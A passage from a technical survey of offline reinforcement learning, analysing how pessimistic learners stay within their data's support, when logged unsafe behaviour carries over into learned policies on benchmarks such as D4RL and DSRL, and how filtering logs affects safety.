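$$c_\mu(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\mu(s,a)=0\\[2pt]0&\text{if }\mu(s,a)>0\end{cases}$$

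Li, Misra and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_\mu}(\pi)\le 0$$

where $J_f(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of $f$ under policy $\pi$. This is a CMDP with a cost limit of zero, and its cost counts steps outside the data.

A log determines the reward only inside its support, so many reward functions fit it equally well. The proof uses all those that match the log inside the support and take any value between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. A learner is admissible if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every one of these functions. One of them gives a large penalty for each step outside the support. A policy that often left the support would score very poorly under that function, so an admissible learner cannot produce one. A larger $R$ allows a larger penalty and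 corresponds to stronger pessimism.

In an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between $-1$ and 1, the total rewards of two episodes can differ by at most $2H$, so a penalty of $2H+1$ makes any episode that leaves the support worse than any that stays. For 20 steps the penalty is 41. The same penalty deters less when leaving the support is a matter of chance. A policy with a 1 percent chance of taking one step outside loses 0.41 on average, and a reward gain of half a point would outweigh that. The general theorem therefore guarantees only a small probability of leaving the support, which shrinks toward zero as the pessimism and the amount of data grow.

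This tendency to stay within the support over the long run is called "survival instinct". It involves more than choosing a logged action at each step. Suppose a safety driver takes over whenever a test car gets into trouble, and the recording stops at that moment. Every action up to the takeover is in the log, so a program that imitates the log may repeat those actions. A learner with a survival instinct also accounts for later steps, so it avoids the actions that lead to a takeover, because the log contains nothing after that point.

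The proofs cover several pessimistic methods, including a variant of MOReL, in tabular problems. Li, Misra and colleagues state the result for MOPO without proof, and they require a penalty outside the data's support comparable to the largest possible value, which MOPO's usual estimate of model error does not guarantee. They prove nothing about BCQ or CQL. They also leave out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the support, which they acknowledge may matter in practice.

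### Positive data bias

Staying inside the support helps only if the behavior there is good. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy under it. A log is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if, for every reward $\tilde r$ in that set, every policy $\pi$ that solves the constrained problem satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)\le\epsilon$$

The full definition also covers approximate solutions, which may lose a little more. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bias is infinite, and any reward in the set leads to an optimal policy.

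This property is hard to satisfy. When the logged reward is zero everywhere, every policy that stays inside the support solves the constrained problem equally well, so the property requires all of them to do well on the true reward. It fails if the log covers even one bad course of action from start to finish.

A log from an optimal policy has an infinite positive bias, because the only way to stay within its data is to act optimally. Logs from poor policies can also have a positive bias if they have what Li, Misra and colleagues call a length bias, meaning that longer episodes are better. This happens when people or simulators stop an episode as soon as it goes wrong. But an expert who occasionally does something terrible produces a log with no positive bias, even though the log is good for imitation. A driving log with three red-light crossings in every hundred arrivals is an example.

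If we also assume that the log covers everything the best policy would do, a pessimistic learner does well as long as either the reward is correct or the data is positively biased. Li, Misra and colleagues call this double robustness.

### The two conditions for safety

Their Corollary 2 applies the result to safety. If the data covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays within the data's support, then the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. The reward can be wrong, and nobody has to label harm or set a cost limit.

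The first condition concerns the data's support, so even rare unsafe states violate it. Recordings of a test fleet that stops at every red light might qualify. Recordings of ordinary traffic fail the condition if speeding counts as unsafe, because Bogdoll and colleagues found that drivers often exceeded the limit. Data from unsafe drivers can still qualify if an engineer deletes the unsafe states afterwards. The paper also tests this approach on a benchmark with cost labels.

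The second condition is easy to overlook. A car traveling at 60 km/h ten meters before a red light has not yet broken any rule, but it cannot stop in time. Suppose a log contains only approaches like this, and an engineer has deleted everything after the stop line. Every remaining state counts as safe under the rule, but no policy can stay inside the log, so the corollary gives no protection. Li, Misra and colleagues consider both conditions mild. The conditions probably are mild for a log of complete trips by careful drivers, but someone first has to check that every driver was careful.

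### The lava grid

A small example in the paper shows the mechanism. An agent moves through a five-by-five grid for 20 steps, starting in the top right corner. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other move. Once it reaches the key, it can stay there without penalty for the rest of the episode. The log contains 500 episodes, of which 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 all follow the same route into the lava. The recording stops whenever the agent touches lava, although the agent could keep walking through it.

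Imitation fails here because the agent takes the most common logged action in each state. Four in five logged episodes go into the lava, so the agent does too. Its return is $-1.19$, the total for one touch of lava and 19 ordinary moves.

The pessimistic learner in this test is PEVI (pessimistic value iteration). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PEVI's main change to the ordinary Bellman update as subtracting an uncertainty term. In the grid, that term is a constant $\beta$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, the same form as the count penalty at the red light. PEVI also gives the lowest possible value to any state from which the log contains no action at that time step. Because PEVI works backward from the last step, a low value at the point where a recording stops spreads to the moves that lead there.

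With the reward set to zero everywhere, the two routes differ in value only because of pessimism. Suppose that $\beta=1$, the routes part at the start, and the lava route touches lava on its fourth move. The route to the key has 100 examples of each of its 20 steps, so its value is $-20/\sqrt{100}=-2$. The lava route has 400 examples of each of its four moves, which lower its value by only $4/\sqrt{400}=0.2$. But the recording then stops with 16 steps to go, and the paper's formula gives that state a value of $-17$. The lava route's total value is therefore $-17.2$, so the agent goes to the key.

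PEVI reached the key and earned the optimal return of 0.92 whether the rewards were true, zero, random or negated. The grid involves no chance, so the low value at the end of each cut recording was enough without the count penalty. The agent avoids lava because the recordings of it are short, and nothing in the calculation depends on lava being harmful.

### The experiments with wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to see how far the theory carries over to neural networks. They replaced the logged rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true reward. They used five algorithms. The theory covers ATAC and PSPI, which train a policy against a deliberately pessimistic value network. The other three were CQL, IQL (a widely used method without explicit pessimism) and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return and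 has no pessimism setting.

The first set of logs came from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, with five logs for each of three simulated robots. The table lists ATAC's scores on the same scale as the earlier CQL scores, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The "medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, the "medium-replay" logs from many policies of varying quality, and the "medium-expert" logs from a mixture of partly trained and expert behavior.

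| Log | Behavior in the log | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The hopper's episodes end when it falls, so the longer episodes in the medium log are the better ones, and ATAC did better with wrong rewards than with the true one. Episodes of the half-cheetah, a running robot, all last 1,000 steps, so its log has no length bias. On the mixture of medium and expert data, ATAC with wrong rewards scored about half what it did with the true reward, and less than the log's average. On the expert log the reward hardly mattered, as the theory predicts.

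The medium-replay log contains many ways for the hopper to stay upright, most of which move it forward poorly. With the negated reward, PSPI kept the hopper upright for the full 1,000 steps but scored only 31, probably by standing still. This is good evidence that a policy can survive without succeeding at the task. The learner avoided the failure that ended episodes, and the reward determined how it behaved while upright.

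The second set came from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each of 15 tasks, the log had 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with noise added. ATAC succeeded at inserting a peg 82 percent of the time with the true reward, 88 percent with zero rewards and 92 percent with the negated reward, compared with 58 percent for imitation. CQL's success rate at opening a door fell from 82 percent with the true reward to 7 percent with zero rewards and 0 percent with the negated reward.

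The researchers built a positive bias into the Meta-World logs by ending each episode when the arm reached its goal and marking the goal as a state where it could stay. Failed episodes timed out after 500 steps. In the original version of the tasks, every episode lasts 500 steps, and the paper acknowledges that such data would generally have no positive bias. The same arm movements can therefore produce data with or without this bias, depending on how someone set up the recording.

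The hopper and walker results also depend on a change to the data. Before training on wrong rewards, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. They explain that without this deletion the agent "can stay within support by falling", because a recorded ending acts as a state where the robot remains forever. The deletion accounts for much of the improvement on the hopper's random log, where episodes last 22 steps on average. With the true reward, ATAC's policy lasted 79 steps when trained with the falls and 567 without them. With wrong rewards and the falls deleted, it lasted between 553 and 959 steps.

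The deletion also makes CQL's failures hard to interpret. On the walker's medium log, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward, 2.0 with zeros and 14.5 with the negated reward. It also scored only 2.1 with the true reward and the falls deleted, so the low scores with the wrong rewards may not show sensitivity to the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable when the data has no marked endings. Whatever the cause, the result gives little reason to rely on a survival instinct in CQL.

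Tuning somewhat inflates the results. For the four algorithms with a pessimism setting, the researchers tried up to four combinations of settings for each log and each reward, and kept the one that scored best on the true task. An engineer with only a wrong reward could not make that choice. The choice was also noisy on D4RL, where it rested on two training runs per combination. In one case, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs and 58.8 in the ten final runs.

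### How much variety should a log have?

Li, Misra and colleagues conclude from the medium-replay results that a more varied dataset can do harm when the reward is unreliable. This goes against the common advice to make data collection as exploratory as possible. A more varied dataset contains more good options and more bad ones, and the learner needs a reliable reward to tell them apart.

The more recent *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports a contrasting result in scheduling. A conservative learner had an advantage when its log held random schedules, because the log then showed the results of many more choices. The reward measured exactly what the schedulers wanted to minimize, the total time to finish all jobs. Removing either the complete trajectories or the accurate reward shrank or reversed the advantage. This is compatible with the earlier result, and together they suggest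 that wide coverage helps safety only if the reward reflects the harm.

### When unsafe behavior runs to full length

The hidden constraint protects against a harm only if the harmful action, or something that inevitably follows it, lies outside the support. For example, a courier who runs a red light usually completes the trip, so the log contains both the crossing and everything that follows. This means $c_\mu$ is 0 for both driving on and stopping. The constraint permits either action, and the policy's choice between them depends on the reward.

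Other algorithms share MOPO's guarantee, under which the program earns about as much as reckless couriers do. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimistic algorithms can compete with any policy that the data covers well.

Li, Misra and colleagues did not test unsafe episodes that run to full length, but what PEVI would do with them is easy to calculate on their grid. The two variants here use the same 500 episodes and change only when the recording stops. In the first, it never stops early, so the 400 lava episodes continue until step 20 without reaching the key. In the second, the lava episodes again run to step 20, but the recording stops when the agent reaches the key, which takes nine moves, and nobody marks the key as a place where the agent can stay. The table gives PEVI's choice with $\beta=1$, followed by the values of the chosen route and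 the other route.

| Recording stops | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the lava (as in the paper) | Key (−1.1 against −34.2) | Key (−2.0 against −17.2) | Key (−2.9 against −17.2) |
| Never early | Key (−1.1 against −2.2) | Lava (−1.0 against −2.0) | Lava (0.2 against −2.9) |
| At the key | Lava (−2.2 against −23.0) | Lava (−1.0 against −12.9) | Lava (0.2 against −14.7) |

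When the recording never stops early, the agent is no longer protected against wrong rewards. With zero rewards, it prefers the lava because the log has four times as many examples of it. With the true reward, it still goes to the key at this level of pessimism, but only by a small margin. If $\beta$ rises above 2.11, the larger penalty on the less common route outweighs the true reward, and the agent walks into the lava.

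### Data that is biased the wrong way

In the last row of the table, the agent chooses lava under every reward, including the true one. The pessimism that led it to avoid lava in the original grid now leads it to avoid the key, because the successful recordings are the short ones.

Something similar could happen to the delivery firm if its app stopped recording a trip once the courier was ten minutes behind schedule. Couriers who stop at every light would fall behind and have their records cut off, while those who run the lights would have complete records. A pessimistic learner would treat the end of a careful courier's record as the worst possible outcome and learn to avoid careful driving. The firm could correct its reward and still get the same policy, because the log would contain no complete careful trips. It would have to record such trips in full or tell the algorithm that a late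 courier comes to no harm.

Li, Misra and colleagues warn that the bias in logged data may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behavior. They add that offline learning can absorb social biases in its data, such as racial or gender bias, and that giving the data new rewards does not easily correct them. They present this as a consequence of the survival instinct and did not test it. The reasoning is sound, though, because a policy that stays the same under every wrong reward may also stay the same under a better one.

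An engineer can check for this before spending effort on the reward. Li, Misra and colleagues propose training with each of the three wrong rewards and measuring how far the worst result falls short of the best achievable return:

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

If the best achievable score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 for the hopper's medium log and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's medium-expert log.

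Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences already use such tests to choose their data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards and treats a log as unsuitable if offline learning does well on it despite them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a policy on zeroed rewards as a baseline, and notes that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward when the log contains only expert demonstrations.

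Training a policy on zeroed rewards and counting its violations instead of its return would provide another check for harmful behavior copied from the data, alongside comparing the policy's violation rate with the log's. If a car trained on zeroed rewards runs as many red lights as one trained on the firm's reward, small changes to the reward are unlikely to stop the behavior.

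## How much unsafe behavior carries over in experiments?

A direct experiment would train a plain conservative learner, such as BCQ or CQL, on a log containing many violations, give it only the reward, and count the violations it commits. Researchers have mostly tested two related cases instead: imitation, which copies the log and ignores the reward, and conservative learners that already include a penalty for cost. Both exceed the cost limit on most tasks, but it is harder to tell how much of the excess comes from the log.

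### A benchmark with a cost for every step

Most of the evidence comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks by Liu and colleagues. SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 tasks, BulletSafetyGym 8 with shorter episodes, and the driving simulator MetaDrive 9. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit. In the driving tasks, a car incurs cost for colliding, leaving the road or speeding.

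The researchers made the robot logs by training safe reinforcement learning algorithms under many different cost limits and pooling the trajectories. The driving logs come from a rule-based driver set to different levels of aggressiveness. A filter then removed trajectories whose reward and cost were close to those of many others. This gives each log a wide range of behavior, but the benchmark's designers partly decided how common unsafe behavior would be, and an imitator copies those proportions.

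Each method trains separately for three cost limits, with three random seeds per limit and 20 test episodes per trained policy. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. The published score averages the normalized costs. If a policy ignores the limit and always has a cost return of $C$, its score in SafetyGymnasium is

$$\frac13\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)\approx\frac{C}{34.3}$$

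The strictest limit has the most influence on the score. A policy with a cost return of 40 satisfies two of the three limits, but its score of 1.17 counts as unsafe.

### Imitation and BCQ-Lag on the full logs

BC-All is behavior cloning, or plain imitation, trained on the entire log. BCQ-Lag is BCQ with a cost penalty whose weight rises while the policy exceeds the cost limit. Liu and colleagues present selected tasks in the body of their paper and the full set in an appendix, and the table gives average normalized costs for both.

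| Suite | BC-All, selected tasks | BCQ-Lag, selected tasks | BC-All, all tasks | BCQ-Lag, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 2.30 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.29 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 3.35 | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.11 |
| MetaDrive | 2.09 | 1.01 | 2.06 | 2.05 |

BC-All's score of 2.30 corresponds to an average cost return of about 79, just under the loosest limit of 80. BC-All scored above 1 on 31 of the 38 tasks, including all nine driving tasks, and BCQ-Lag did so on 30. The data clearly affects imitation, since behavior cloning mostly stayed within the limits when Liu and colleagues trained it only on safe trajectories.

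On the selected tasks, BCQ-Lag looks worse than imitation in both robot suites, but over all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks it does slightly better. Counting tasks is clearer than averaging them, and BCQ-Lag had the higher cost on 25 of the 38. It also earned more reward on average in every suite. This is what to expect from a learner that selects the highest-reward behavior in a log where reward and cost tend to rise together, although BCQ-Lag's cost penalty should have prevented it.

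One task strongly influences these averages. On HalfCheetahVelocity, where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit, BC-All scored 13.1 and BCQ-Lag scored 18.21. Those scores account for 38 percent of BC-All's average of 2.30 and 42 percent of BCQ-Lag's average of 2.88.

The same task also shows that a policy can behave less safely than any run in its log. The highest cost return in the log is 250, which would score about 7.3. BC-All's score implies a cost return of about 449, so its policy was over the speed limit far more often than any logged run. Imitation doesn't use the reward, so reward-seeking cannot explain the excess. The policy may have blended fast and slow runs and settled at a speed just above the limit, where it incurs cost at many more steps than a run that exceeds the limit only briefly. Compounding errors could have the same effect.

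BCQ-Lag scored even higher and earned more reward than the best run recorded for the task. It may have combined fast stretches from different trajectories, like the program that runs all ten lights even though no courier ran them all on one trip.

Unsafe data does not always produce an unsafe policy. On Walker2dVelocity, BC-All and BCQ-Lag both earned a normalized reward of 0.79, but BC-All had a cost of 3.88 and BCQ-Lag only 0.17. BCQ-Lag evidently found safe behavior that earned just as much reward, and its cost penalty was enough to favor that behavior.

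### The same methods under stricter limits

More recent results look much worse at first sight. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports normalized costs on CarButton1 of 6.19 for imitation and 6.68 for BCQ-Lag, compared with 1.38 and 1.63 in Liu and colleagues. On CarGoal2 it reports 3.30 and 4.72, compared with 1.05 and 1.44.

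Much of the increase in cost scores comes from the limits. Keswani and colleagues use a single limit of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other suites, so the same behavior gets a higher score. Imitation does not use the limit, so its scores can be converted back into cost returns and compared directly.

| Task | Imitation, Liu and colleagues | Imitation, Keswani and colleagues | Costliest logged trajectory |
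|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 47 | 62 | 250 |
| CarGoal2 | 36 | 33 | 200 |
| AntVelocity | 128 | 122 | 250 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 449 | 179 | 250 |

The two figures for the same simple method agree fairly well on the first three tasks. On HalfCheetahVelocity, they differ by a factor of 2.5 and only one exceeds the maximum in the log, so the most dramatic number in the benchmark is one of the least dependable.

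BCQ-Lag's scores do not convert this way, because it trains for a particular limit. A stricter limit should increase the penalty and lower the cost return. Yet at a limit of 10, Keswani and colleagues report a normalized cost of 57.06 for BCQ-Lag on HalfCheetahVelocity, or about 571 in an episode of 1,000 steps. BCQ-Lag had a higher cost than imitation on 17 of their 26 tasks, roughly the same share as in the original benchmark.

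### The safe dataset mismatch

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, blame the data. They compare the policies that produced a log with $\pi^*$, the policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit. Writing $V_r$ for expected reward and $V_c$ for expected cost, they define two classes of policy:

$$\text{tempting: }V_r^{\pi}>V_r^{\pi^*}\qquad\qquad\text{conservative: }V_r^{\pi}<V_r^{\pi^*}\ \text{ and }\ V_c^{\pi}<V_c^{\pi^*}$$

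Each dataset is named after the policy that produced it. Tempting policies earn more reward than $\pi^*$, the highest-reward safe policy, so they all break the safety limit. "Conservative" here describes cautious behavior in the log, not conservatism about poorly covered actions.

Whether a log is tempting depends on the limit. Suppose each red light a courier runs adds 1 to a trip's reward, and the couriers in a log run four lights per trip on average. If the limit is two lights per trip, the best safe policy runs two and earns less than the couriers, so the log is tempting. If the limit is six, the best safe policy runs six and earns more than the couriers, so the log is conservative. Some harmful logs are neither, such as one from couriers who run many lights but earn little reward because bad routes make them late.

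Yao and colleagues describe the usual training objective as reward, minus a weighted cost, minus a penalty for distance from the behavior policy. The distance penalty pulls the learner toward violations if the behavior policy is tempting, and toward low reward if it is conservative. They call this conflict between the behavior policy and the desired one the "safe dataset mismatch".

They support the diagnosis with a bound on the gap between the expected cost of the learned policy $\pi$ and that of $\pi^*$:

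$$\left|V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{\pi^*}\right|\le\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(D_{TV}\big(d^{D},d^{*}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{*}}\big[D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, $d^D$ is the distribution of states in the log, and $d^*$ is the distribution of states that $\pi^*$ visits. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the learned policy runs a red light 80 percent of the time and $\pi^*$ runs it 10 percent of the time, the distance between them at that light is 0.7. The first distance in the bound compares the states visited, and the second compares the actions taken in those states.

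A large mismatch makes the right-hand side large, which allows a large violation but does not prove one. With $C_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is 200. Discounted cost then lies between 0 and 100, so the costs of any two policies can differ by at most 100. The bound therefore adds no information once the two distances add up to 0.5.

The bound also covers gaps in either direction. If the log came from couriers who never left the depot, its states would be far from those of $\pi^*$ and the bound would be very large, but a policy that copied them would harm nobody. Proving that a log forces a violation would require a lower bound on cost. The earlier red-light formula for CQL's penalized objective gives one in a simple case, where violations earn more reward and their rate therefore cannot fall below the log's.

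The proof also has a gap. The first distance should compare $\pi^*$ with the learned policy, but the bound uses the log instead. Yao and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the learned policy's distribution of states generally lies between the log's and that of $\pi^*$. They do not prove this, and one of their results is hard to reconcile with it.

### Results on tempting logs

To test the diagnosis, Yao and colleagues built tempting logs from six BulletSafetyGym tasks, leaving few examples of safe behavior. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast in one direction and incurs cost for speeding or crossing a boundary. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving around a circle and incurs cost for leaving a permitted strip. The cost limit is 20. BEAR-Lag adds the same kind of cost penalty to BEAR, which tries to keep the policy within the support of the data.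 The table shows the mean normalized cost and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Task | Imitation | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 2.04 ± 1.32 | 1.96 ± 0.88 | 4.38 ± 0.28 |
| CarRun | 1.50 ± 1.11 | 2.31 ± 3.22 | 8.44 ± 0.62 |
| DroneRun | 3.48 ± 0.68 | 5.19 ± 1.08 | 3.72 ± 3.22 |
| BallCircle | 2.53 ± 0.15 | 2.62 ± 0.29 | 2.84 ± 0.28 |
| CarCircle | 3.39 ± 0.85 | 3.25 ± 0.28 | 2.89 ± 0.84 |
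| DroneCircle | 3.29 ± 0.18 | 3.90 ± 0.55 | 4.03 ± 0.51 |

All 18 average costs exceed the limit. BCQ-Lag has a higher average cost than imitation on four tasks, but the difference is larger than either method's standard deviation only on DroneRun and DroneCircle. On BallCircle, the two methods' average costs are practically equal.

The comparison on CarRun depends on a single run, so BCQ-Lag's average is weak evidence of what it usually does on this task. Costs cannot be negative, so three runs with a mean of 2.31 and a standard deviation of 3.22 must include two within the limit and one at about six or seven times the limit.

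Yao and colleagues attribute the violations of BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag to the regularization, which pushes the policy toward unsafe behavior. This can explain costs up to the log's average but cannot by itself explain higher ones, because the pull toward the logged behavior weakens as the policy approaches it. If imitation is a fair measure of that average, something else must have raised the cost on DroneRun and DroneCircle. Possible causes are the reward, since BCQ-Lag earned more of it than imitation on both tasks, and an error in the estimated cost.

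BEAR-Lag's result on CarRun fits the explanation least. A normalized cost of 8.44 at a limit of 20 means a cost return of about 169 in an episode of 200 steps. In the original CarRun log, no trajectory has a cost return above 40. If the learned policy's states were a mixture of those in the log and those that $\pi^*$ visits, its cost would lie between the log's cost and that of $\pi^*$, well below 169. BEAR-Lag also earned much less reward than imitation, 0.55 against 0.94. If the policy had exceeded the cost limit because doing so earned more reward, its reward should have been high, so this looks more like a breakdown in training.

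### Changing only the data or the reference

Changing a method's training data while keeping the method the same gives better evidence for inheritance. Liu and colleagues did this by discarding parts of their logs. In one version, they removed the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the range, which left a tempting log. In another, they removed those from the high-cost half. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, the tempting logs usually led to high cost and high reward, while the other logs tended to reduce cost. Both versions contain less data than the original, so their different effects on cost must come from which trajectories remained.

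In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) varied the policy that the learner has to stay near. They ranked the trajectories in a log by return and trained one imitator each on the top, middle and bottom 5 percent. They then trained TD3, the algorithm behind TD3+BC, with a penalty for distance from one of these imitators instead of from the logged actions. They did this for four D4RL logs of simulated hopping and walking robots.

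The learner that stayed near the top imitator beat the one that stayed near the bottom imitator on all four logs. Each learner did at least about as well as its reference policy. The choice of reference therefore affected the result, even though the learner could use the reward to improve on that reference.

Hu and colleagues measured return, not harm. The effect could be stronger for harm, because optimizing reward pushes a policy away from a reference with low return but may push it toward one with high cost. In the red-light example, CQL's penalized objective led to more violations than the log contained whenever running the light earned more reward. Repeating the experiment with trajectories ranked by cost would test this prediction on a benchmark like DSRL, which already has cost labels.

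### The missing comparison

None of the cost results above comes from the kind of learner the argument is about. Imitation has no value function, so it cannot pick out high-reward violations or lower the value of unfamiliar actions. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag have a value function and a form of conservatism, but they also have a cost penalty. Their violations show that conservatism together with an imperfect cost penalty can fail, but not what conservatism does when the learner has no information about harm.

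Few experiments measure the costs of BCQ, CQL, IQL, TD3+BC or MOPO trained on reward alone. Benchmark comparisons usually leave these methods out because the comparisons are meant to rank methods that try to satisfy a cost limit. The baselines in both *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are imitation and cost-aware methods. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* does use a benchmark with cost labels, but to test its method of deleting unsafe states before training, which is a different question.

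A variant in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer. It is a decision transformer whose only safety mechanism is a desired cost given as an extra input. It learned to pursue reward regardless of the cost limit, and on CarRun it earned more reward than the best logged trajectory but incurred an extremely high cost. This supports the idea that a learner can select harmful behavior for its reward, although the decision transformer is not a conservative method in the sense used here.

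Filling this gap would take little effort. The logs, simulators and cost labels are public, and the standard algorithms run on the logs if one ignores the cost column. Training each algorithm at several strengths of conservatism would also distinguish copying from selection, since only selected harm should fall as conservatism increases.

### Inherited harm or a faulty cost estimate?

Liu and colleagues explain the failures of BCQ-Lag and similar methods differently. In ordinary offline learning, a small error in the value estimates rarely matters much, because the policy only needs to rank actions well. Enforcing a cost limit requires estimates that are accurate in absolute terms. If a policy's true cost return is 60 and the cost critic estimates 15, the policy appears to satisfy a limit of 20, so the penalty doesn't grow. An estimate that is too high makes the policy needlessly cautious.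 *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already called accurate evaluation of violations the key challenge.

The benchmark offers some support for this. When Liu and colleagues trained on larger shares of each log, the cost of most methods fell, and BCQ-Lag was among the most sensitive to the amount of data. If the policy were only copying harmful behavior, more data in the same proportions should barely change its cost. Better cost estimates would explain the improvement, but more data also gives BCQ's generative model more safe actions to imitate.

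The two explanations can both be true. An unsafe log has few examples of safe behavior, which biases the policy toward violations. It also leaves the cost critic little data for estimating the cost of safe behavior, which weakens the training signal meant to prevent those violations.

Since the tasks are simulated, researchers could separate the two by running the trained BCQ-Lag policy and comparing its measured cost with the critic's estimate. If the estimate was 15 and the measured cost was 60, the underestimate was the cause. If both were 60, either the penalty was too weak or the generative model offered too few safe actions.

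A further test would replace the learned cost critic with costs measured in the simulator during training, and keep the log, the reward and the conservatism the same. Any violations that disappeared would have come from errors in the cost estimate. Running the test on both a tempting log and a balanced one would show how many of the remaining violations depend on the data.

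## Can the unsafe data be removed or reshaped?

An engineer who has cost labels can change the log before training, so that a policy that stays close to the log also stays close to safer behavior. In the delivery firm's log, 800 of 1,000 couriers ran the red light and 200 stopped. Deleting the 800 crossings leaves stopping as the only logged action at that junction. A policy trained with discrete BCQ then stops every time, whatever the rewards. So does a policy that optimizes CQL's penalized objective, because the penalty for driving on becomes infinite.

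Model-based methods benefit less reliably. The firm's log still contains many crossings on green, and a model trained on them may confidently predict what happens when the car crosses on red. MOPO and MOReL would then apply little or no penalty to that crossing, and a reward for speed would favor it.

### Keeping only the safe trajectories

The simplest filter discards every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues trained one imitator, BC-Safe, on the remaining trajectories and another, BC-All, on the full log. On their selected SafetyGymnasium tasks, average normalized cost fell from 2.30 with BC-All to 0.60 with BC-Safe, and average normalized reward fell from 0.34 to 0.27. On BulletSafetyGym, cost fell from 3.35 to 0.84 and reward from 0.57 to 0.48. BC-Safe exceeded the limit on 4 of the 23 selected tasks, and BC-All on 17.

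The two imitation policies differ only in their training data, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a policy learns unsafe behavior from that data. On HalfCheetahVelocity, filtering the data cut the normalized cost from 13.1 to 0.54, while reward fell only from 0.97 to 0.88.

BC-Safe did worse at driving. Its average cost on the three selected MetaDrive tasks was 1.2, and its reward was 0.20, less than half of BC-All's 0.49. Nearly all the excess cost came from one task, a difficult road with sparse traffic, where BC-Safe's cost was 3.25 and BC-All's was 1.80. Every trip in BC-Safe's data met the cost limit, so a perfect copy would have met it on average too. The violations must come from departures from the behavior in the data, probably because small errors took the car into situations that the few remaining trips did not cover.

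This filter also depends on the limit. With a limit of 10, a trip with nine violations stays in the log. If the limit changes, the engineer has to filter and train again. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines the filter with relabeling, for a model that takes the remaining cost budget as an input. At deployment that budget starts at the limit, but most safe trajectories have a total cost below the limit, so few match the deployment setting. The method therefore relabels the costs of every safe trajectory so that it starts with the full budget, without changing its states or actions.

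### Safe trips that combine into an unsafe one

Even if every trajectory in a log meets the cost limit, the log can still support a policy that exceeds it. Suppose two couriers stop at the same depot halfway through their trips. One runs 9 red lights before the depot and 1 after it, and the other runs 1 before and 9 after. Each trip has a cost of 10, so both pass a filter with a limit of 10. A policy that follows the first courier to the depot and the second courier from there would have a cost of 18.

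A learner that combines parts of different trajectories can follow the first courier to the depot and the second courier from there. If running lights saves time, this is the highest-reward route the log supports, and its cost is 18. The log also supports a trip with a cost of 2, but training on reward alone does not favor it.

This problem affects imitation less. A program that copies each half with equal probability has a cost of 18 on a quarter of its trips, 10 on half and 2 on the rest. Its average cost is 10, which still satisfies the limit. BC-Safe's good results therefore do not show that the same filter would work for BCQ or CQL, which are designed to find the best combination.

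The gap grows with the number of places where trajectories meet. If trips have ten segments, and for each segment some courier used the whole budget of 10 on it, the worst combination has a total cost of 100. Adding the cost so far to the state would prevent this, because arriving at the depot after nine violations would be a different state from arriving after one. In the example, the log would then show only the careful second half following the reckless first half. But each state would have fewer examples.

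### Deleting only the costly steps

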